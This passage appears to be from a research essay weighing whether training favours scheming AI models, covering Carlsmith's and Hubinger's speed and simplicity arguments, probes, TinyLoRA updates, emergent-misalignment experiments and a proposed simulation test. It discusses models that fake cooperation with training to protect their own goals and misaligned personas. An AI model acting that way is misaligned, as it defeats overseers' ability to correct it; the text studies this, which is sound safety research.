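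A model can take more serial steps when it reasons in writing. Ten steps are 0.086% of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound for one token from Gemma 3 27B, but about 0.000086% of the bound for 1,000 tokens. If the model made the decision once and referred back to it, the share of steps used would therefore be slightly less than the simplicity saving of 0.0001%. Carlsmith's thousandfold difference would disappear, but most of it would return if the model had to decide again at every token.

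Developers could try to bias training towards speed by penalising long written reasoning. Hubinger suggests that this would favour the shortest reasoning that works for each input, rather than set one limit for all inputs. On easy inputs, scheming would add unnecessary reasoning, so the model might not do it. On inputs that required complicated reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to do well, so he expects such a model to be deceptive on only some inputs.

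Carlsmith doubts that the difference in either speed or simplicity is large enough to be decisive. Training may not optimise a model hard enough for a difference of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters to affect the result. Other choices, such as when developers stop training or how much space they give the model for written reasoning, could easily matter more.

### Does a bias towards speed generalise badly?

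Hubinger accepts that speed counts against schemers but doesn't expect it to prevent them. Developers build bigger models because they perform better, and he thinks they perform better because more computation lets them use simpler algorithms. Developers who wanted a competitive model would therefore avoid a strong bias towards speed.

Hubinger's main evidence is an experiment on "double descent", in which researchers trained language models of different sizes on a translation task. As the models got bigger, their errors on new examples fell, rose, and then fell again. Errors were highest at around the size where models first became able to fit the training data almost perfectly. He treats choosing the smallest model that fits the data as a way of choosing the one that computes least. That model generalised worst of those on the graph, so he concludes that a bias towards speed is uncompetitive.

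But the researchers varied the size of the models' internal representations, which changes the number of parameters as well as the amount of computation. Carlsmith treats the number of parameters an algorithm uses as a measure of *simplicity*. The smallest model that fits the data could therefore equally well represent a bias towards simplicity, in which case the graph would show that simplicity generalises badly.

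Hubinger could reply that a larger network may contain an algorithm with a shorter description, despite having more weights. That is plausible, since some of the weights may be unused or redundant. But his interpretation then depends on simplicity meaning re-writing simplicity rather than a small parameter count. The graph doesn't measure re-writing simplicity, so it can't confirm that the larger models' algorithms were shorter.

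The experiment is also a poor test of Carlsmith's estimate, which is about serial steps, because widening a network's internal representations adds mostly parallel computation. Researchers could better separate computation from the number of weights by running the same layers more or fewer times. If the models that ran their layers fewer times generalised worse, that would be much stronger evidence for Hubinger's claim.

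Carlsmith mentions another objection, by Rohin Shah, that today's models don't fit their training data perfectly, so it is unclear how much the point where a model first does so matters for them. An audience member asked Hubinger whether he would be more optimistic if double descent turned out to be easy to eliminate. Hubinger said that he sees it as evidence about inductive biases, not as the problem itself. He also predicted that double descent should disappear if researchers searched through models from simplest to most complex, because the first model to fit the data well would also generalise best. Testing this would require a way to rank models by simplicity that doesn't just count their parameters.

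### Which quantity each argument needs

For each argument, the table gives the quantity that would have to be measured and how far a probe could help.

| Argument | Quantity it depends on | Does a probe measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| A schemer can have a shorter goal | Description length of the goal, given the rest of the model | No |
| There are more possible schemers | How likely training is to produce each possible model | No |
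| Scheming needs extra machinery in the weights | Description length of the whole model | No |
| A schemer's goal may be easier to point at in the world model | Pointing cost | At most part of it: the size of a successful probe limits the cost of reading the concept, but not of pursuing it |
| A schemer has to do extra reasoning | Computational cost, in operations or serial steps | No, but success at an early layer gives an upper limit on the serial steps needed for that concept |
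| Shallow networks have trouble with chains of if-then reasoning | Serial steps | Same as above |
| Networks avoid abrupt changes in behaviour | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | No |
| A bias towards speed generalises badly | Performance on new data as computation varies and description length stays the same | No |

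## Whether a concept that is easy to read makes a goal that is easy to learn

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith thinks the best simplicity argument concerns how simply a model can *point* at a concept, meaning turn something it already represents into something it pursues, because a schemer has to represent the same concepts as other models. A model has to read a concept before it can pursue it, so a probe might seem to measure how simple this pointing is.

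### The cost of pointing

"Pleasure" may be a simpler concept than "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. But once a model has learned both, Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why pursuing one should take more parameters than pursuing the other, since the instruction could be "go for that" in both cases.

The argument for expecting schemers depends on some concepts taking fewer bits to specify than others. Carlsmith illustrates this with a numbered database of concepts. Suppose the developers' goal is at location 12,634, reward on the episode is at location 35,364, and a goal that would lead to scheming is somewhere in the first 100. In binary, these locations take 14, 16 and at most 7 digits, so the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits to specify than the developers' goal and at least 9 fewer than reward on the episode. Because so many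 long-term goals would lead to scheming, at least one of them is fairly likely to have a low-numbered location.

Carlsmith also estimates the largest possible saving. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion) that could become goals, 50 bits are enough to give each a different address, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits per address on average. If the simplest non-schemer goal has an address of average length, a schemer's goal can save at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

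The actual saving could be much smaller, and it would be zero if every address had exactly 50 bits. But some addresses have to be shorter, and an efficient system would give the shortest ones to the concepts the model uses most. Carlsmith points out that if concepts that are prominent in training are easier to pursue, this also helps non-schemers, because reward and the developers' goal are especially prominent. If prominence makes no difference and "maximise hydrogen" happens to have the shortest address, the argument implies that training a model to collect gold coins would tend to produce a schemer whose goal is to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

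However, if each bit saved doubles a model's probability, a 50-bit saving makes the schemer about a quadrillion times as likely as the non-schemer. The bound is therefore reassuring only if training doesn't follow that rule.

### From reading to pointing

The case for using a probe to estimate pointing cost would go roughly like this:

1. To pursue a concept, a network has to read it from its activations.
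2. The smaller the probe that can decode the concept, the fewer weights the network needs to read it.
3. Reading the concept accounts for most of the cost of pointing at it.
4. Training favours goals that cost less to point at.
5. Training therefore favours goals built on concepts that are easy to read.

The first step seems right, and the second is reasonable as an upper limit. In a layer with 8,192 activations, a linear probe needs 8,192 weights, leaving aside its constant. At 8 bits each, the weights take 65,536 bits, more than a thousand times Carlsmith's 50. But the figure is the same for honesty, reward and paperclips, so it can't rank goals that are all linearly readable.

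The two figures differ so much because a 50-bit address selects an item from an existing list, while 65,536 bits describe a direction from scratch. A standard network can't look up a concept by number. If it already has a neuron that responds to the concept, a single new weight from that neuron could be enough. Otherwise, it might need as many as 8,192. A linear probe's success doesn't show how many new weights are needed, because researchers train the probe separately from whatever the network already uses to read the concept.

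The direction may not need 8 bits per weight. In 8,192 dimensions, specifying a direction within 60 degrees of the ideal one takes only about 1,700 bits, and getting within 26 degrees takes about 9,800. If some concepts work with a rougher direction than others, a measure of the precision needed, such as Voita and Titov's variational code, could rank them even though the number of weights can't.

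The third step has more serious problems, one of which is timing. Suppose a model has 80 layers and does most of its planning between layers 30 and 60. A concept that first becomes readable at layer 70 appears too late to guide that planning. Moving to the next token doesn't solve the problem by itself, because attention at any layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. Information from layer 70 can therefore reach layer 71 for the next token, but not layer 30.

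The model could write its conclusion as text and read it on the next pass, which takes extra serial steps. Or, if the concept takes few enough steps to compute, the model could compute it again in earlier layers, which requires extra weights. Pointing at the concept would then include some of the work of representing it, which Carlsmith estimated takes up to a million parameters for a concept like honesty. Two concepts may be equally readable at layer 70, but one may be much easier to point at because it was already readable at layer 5.

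Another problem is that a planner has to use its goal to score imagined outcomes, while a probe usually labels the model's current input. A probe might detect whether there are gold coins in a room. A planner whose goal is to get coins has to predict how many coins each of several plans would lead to. The same direction will work for both only if the network represents imagined coins in much the same way as real ones.

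Planning also makes readout errors more harmful. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 would produce coins. If its readout recognises all 10 but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it will accept about 10 bad plans along with the 10 good ones, despite being 99% accurate. A probe may therefore score well on a concept that is still too hard to read to make a reliable goal.

Finally, a concept can be easy to read from a model that doesn't pursue it. BERT's last layer contains readable information about phrase boundaries that its word predictions barely depend on, and a probe doesn't measure how many weights it would take to make them depend on it more. This number cancels out when we compare two goals if it is the same for every concept, but if it varies, it could easily outweigh the differences in readout complexity. Carlsmith thinks these differences are even harder to estimate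 than the complexity of the concepts.

### Which features fine-tuning uses

The fifth step could be true even if the argument for it fails. Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a network that already represents many features learns which to use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) gave models a choice between a target feature, which always determined the correct label, and a shortcut that usually accompanied it.

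In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical. The target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The researchers added ungrammatical sentences that had the shortcut but not the target, as 0% to 50% of the training data. They recorded the smallest proportion at which the model classified new sentences almost perfectly.

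They measured how easy each feature was to extract with the online code described earlier. Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to use it even without counterexamples.

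The effect was large in an experiment with artificial data, where a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the target and shortcut had similar codelengths (0.29 and 0.36 kilobits), and the network learned to use the target when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, its codelength was 398 kilobits, and the network kept using the shortcut even when many training examples contradicted it.

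This is good evidence that what a network can learn quickly affects what it ends up using. It is weaker evidence about readout complexity, because Lovering and colleagues calculated the codelengths "without freezing any parameters". The whole network could change as it learned a feature, so a short codelength might mean either that the feature was already readable or that the network could easily learn to compute it. The harder artificial features also took more computation. For example, to compare the first and last numbers, the network had to keep one of them in memory through the whole sequence. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability *causes* a model to use a feature.

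*MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document retrieval systems, describes extractability as predictive of shortcut use. It cites a 2022 finding that when gender was easier to extract from language models, they were more biased in classifying biographies and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. But *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that when methods were used to make models rely less on a bias, the bias became easier to extract. So a feature can become easier to extract without the model relying on it more.

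The image classifier discussed earlier also relied most on features that became readable early. The network may come to rely on features because they are already easy to read, or training may make features easier to read once the network relies on them.

### How few bits can change a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning can change what a model does with far fewer numbers than it takes to write down a direction. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained language models on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

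W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the few directions along which the original matrix has the largest effect, and the P's are fixed random matrices that mix those directions. Training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, which different matrices can share.

Training just 13 coefficients of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, raised the score of a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of grade-school word problems. Training a single coefficient raised it by about 4 points. In another evaluation, the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before training and 91.8% afterwards, so some of the 15-point gain may reflect how the researchers tested it. But the model also improved on harder problems. Its average score over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 coefficients, and to 55.2% when all the weights could change.

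This may help explain how pointing could take far fewer than 65,536 bits. The update is short because it reuses directions from the model's own weights, so it doesn't have to describe them. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates, which suggests that pointing could take fewer bits as models grow. However, their training brought out an ability to solve problems and may not have changed what the model pursues. Qwen may also have seen similar problems before, in which case it had less to learn.

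In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied TinyLoRA to ten models from four families. They replaced gradient descent with a search that tries different coefficients and counts how many problems the model solves with each. With up to four coefficients, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning, and its lead was clearest on Qwen models. At this scale, a useful update has so few coefficients that a search can find it without gradients.

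The type of training matters. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 coefficients to imitate worked solutions, the model reached only 83%. They suggest that a model trained by imitation must absorb many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward contains little information but almost all of it is relevant. If the model attempts each problem four times and each attempt is marked right or wrong, the rewards provide at most 4 bits per problem. Specifying a 50-bit address could then take as few as 13 problems, while specifying all 65,536 bits of a direction would take at least 16,384. This is one reason reinforcement learning might learn goals with short pointers first. The advantage would be smaller if many different directions worked equally well, because training wouldn't have to determine every bit.

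Even if a short update exists, training may be unlikely to find it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measure how much a model has learned by the number of bits needed to describe its update, given the original model. They use this number to prove a limit on how much worse the model will do on new problems than on its training problems. Their compressed updates kept 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

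The proof assigns each update a prior probability that halves with every additional bit, the same rule that would make a 50-bit saving so important. But this prior was chosen for the proof, which holds however researchers find the update. Zhu and colleagues got their best results by training a large update first, then training a small one to imitate the result. On mathematics, rewards averaged 10% higher with this method than when they trained the small update directly for the same number of steps. Direct training therefore missed better solutions that were just as short, which is evidence against assuming that gradient descent reliably finds the shortest pointer.

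### Narrow and broad solutions

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to the question of goals. Researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. It could have learned only the narrow behaviour, so this broader change is some evidence about what training favours.

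Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They varied the rank of the change to each weight matrix. A rank-one change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so changing a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix this way takes 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million to change every entry independently.

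| Rank of the weight changes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights freely, only 0.3% of the answers were misaligned. They think that a model with little room to change reuses a "misaligned persona" it already represents, while one with more room learns to write insecure code separately from that persona.

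To test this, they pushed the model's activations towards the persona and measured how the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope of the loss was −0.52 on insecure code, compared with −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. After fine-tuning with all the weights, the slope on insecure code was only −0.004. The persona was useful at the start of fine-tuning, but the model no longer needed it by the end.

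Readability doesn't explain the difference. The persona was readable before the model had learned to follow instructions, with an AUROC of about 0.89, and whether the model came to use it in training depended on the rank of the changes. Pushing that earlier model towards the persona mostly made its answers incoherent. In a smaller Qwen model, pushing activations towards the persona during training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment. When the training data were bad medical advice, pushing away from the persona raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%, while pushing in random directions did not. The persona affects behaviour, but moving activations along its readable direction does not reliably make the model adopt or avoid it in training.

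A rank-one change is also much larger than a pointer. Researchers usually apply it to every weight matrix, and according to Morris and colleagues, this takes at least 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What has to be specified | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Address of one concept among 2^50 | 1 | 50 |
| TinyLoRA update with 13 coefficients | 13 | 208 |
| A direction among 8,192 activations, at 8 bits each | 8,192 | 65,536 |
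| Rank-one changes throughout Llama 3 8B, at 16 bits each | about 3 million | about 48 million |

Rank-one experiments therefore show that a restricted change can have broad effects, but not that the change is anywhere near 50 bits long.

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions more directly and found the broad one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but none led to a solution that fitted the training data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in its alignment scores on those questions afterwards, so what a model represents beforehand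 does seem to affect how it generalises. But they used only low-rank fine-tuning, the method for which Drake and Eberstadt found the most reuse of the persona when training on insecure code.

This evidence calls for some caution. Drake and Eberstadt studied one model family, and the effect of rank did not appear in its 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. Fine-tuning all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned, so full fine-tuning does not always produce the narrow solution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial properties of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. A model may give misaligned answers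 without pursuing any long-term goal.

### What gradient descent favours

If simplicity matters only because it leaves more weights for earning reward, a shorter pointer helps only when weights are scarce. The rank experiments are consistent with this, because the model stopped relying on the persona to write insecure code when it had enough capacity to learn the task separately.

Training might also tend toward simple solutions just because they are simple. Carlsmith discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who treat gradient descent as roughly equivalent to choosing random weights until the network fits the data. If random weights usually produce simple functions, training will tend to produce them too. In one of their experiments, on networks that map several yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output, functions whose outputs were easier to compress appeared more often.

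A theoretical result known as the Levin bound seems to support this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects the result is nearly trivial, because one can use the probabilities themselves to give likely functions short descriptions. He finds the experiments more informative, since they measure simplicity with an ordinary compression method. The bound limits the probability of complex functions but doesn't guarantee that every simple function is likely.

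Even a strong bias of this kind wouldn't be a bias towards short pointers, because a network with random weights has no world model to point into. The function in the formula is also the network's complete behaviour, so two models that behave identically on every input have the same K(f), whatever their goals. A schemer's K(f) can differ from a non-schemer's only if the schemer would eventually behave differently, and then the relevant comparison is between the complete behaviour of each model. A simplicity bias may also help networks learn because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith notes that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to goals, since there is no "true" goal for a network to discover.

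Bayesian learning gives another reason not to equate a simplicity bias with a preference for short descriptions. As a Bayesian learner sees more data, its preference among equally accurate solutions depends on how many nearby weight settings work almost as well. *Simple versus Short* explains that in simple models this amounts to counting the parameters that matter, but in neural networks it doesn't. Suppose that changing a parameter by h increases the loss by h² in one network and h⁴ in another. To keep the increase below 0.0001, the parameter has to stay within 0.01 of its best value in the first network, but only within 0.1 in the second. Both networks use the parameter, but it can vary ten times as much in the second, which makes that network simpler by the Bayesian measure.

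*Simple versus Short* shows that a program can gain this kind of tolerance by correcting its own errors as it runs. It could, for example, repeat a calculation several times and take a majority vote. Bayesian learning can favour a program that corrects its errors over an equally accurate one of the same length that doesn't, even though error correction takes more computation. For the same reason, it might favour a goal that the network reads in several redundant ways over one with the shortest possible pointer. But researchers don't yet know how Bayesian learning relates to the training of real networks, or whether that training favours error correction.

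A strong bias towards short pointers could also undermine the motive for scheming. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model can't protect its goal by cooperating with training unless that goal is the simplest available. Hubinger has replied that a model might cooperate anyway, in case it turns out to be the kind of model that training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would expect to be favoured if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

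### A test with matched pairs

None of these experiments varies readout complexity and computational cost separately, but a small simulation could. Each box in the simulation would have 16 tags, each +1 or −1, and a network would have to take several steps to reach a box. Researchers would first train the network to predict which box each route leads to and to report certain facts about that box. They would then reward it for choosing boxes with a particular property and count how many episodes it takes to learn this.

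The properties would come in pairs:

| Pair | Readout complexity | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|
| One tag, or the parity of all 16 tags, with each stored in one activation | Same | 0 gates or 15 |
| The parity stored in one activation, or hidden in two | 1 bit of linear V-information or 0 | 15 gates or 16 |
| One tag readable from the start, or only from a late layer | Same at the late layer | 0 gates or 1 |

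To hide the parity, the network would store a random number r, equal to +1 or −1, in one activation and r times the parity in another. A linear probe could not recover the parity from these activations, but multiplying them would. To delay a tag, researchers could multiply it by r at the input and supply r only at the late layer.

If readout complexity determines which goals are easy to learn, the network should learn both goals in the first pair equally quickly, and should learn the readable parity faster than the hidden one. If it learns to pursue the single tag faster than the 16-tag parity, the third pair would help show whether this is because the tag is available earlier. Researchers would need to match the properties on how often they occur and how much variance they explain. They should also reverse the order in which the network learns the properties, because Lampinen and colleagues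 found that this order affects how strongly a network represents them.

Computing the parity of 16 tags also takes more weights than copying one tag, so description length might explain a difference within the first pair. A recurrent network could separate description length from the amount of computation, because it can use the same weights to compute the parity of 4 tags in 3 steps or of 16 tags in 15. Researchers could also estimate the pointing cost of each property as the number of bits in the smallest TinyLoRA update that makes the network choose the right boxes. If that number differs between two equally readable properties, readout complexity is not a good substitute for pointing cost.

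Researchers would still need to check that the network pursues the property and hasn't just learned a habit. They could block the usual routes and see whether it finds new ones to the right boxes, or change its representation of a predicted box and see whether it chooses a different route. They could also reward boxes that have both properties in a pair, then offer a choice between a box with only one of them and a box with only the other. This would show which goal training produces when both goals would earn the same reward.

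The test would be harder to run on a language model, because nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed to compute a concept like honesty. Researchers could start with concepts for which they control the amount, such as the parity of a string of digits in a document, and reward the model for choosing documents by that concept.
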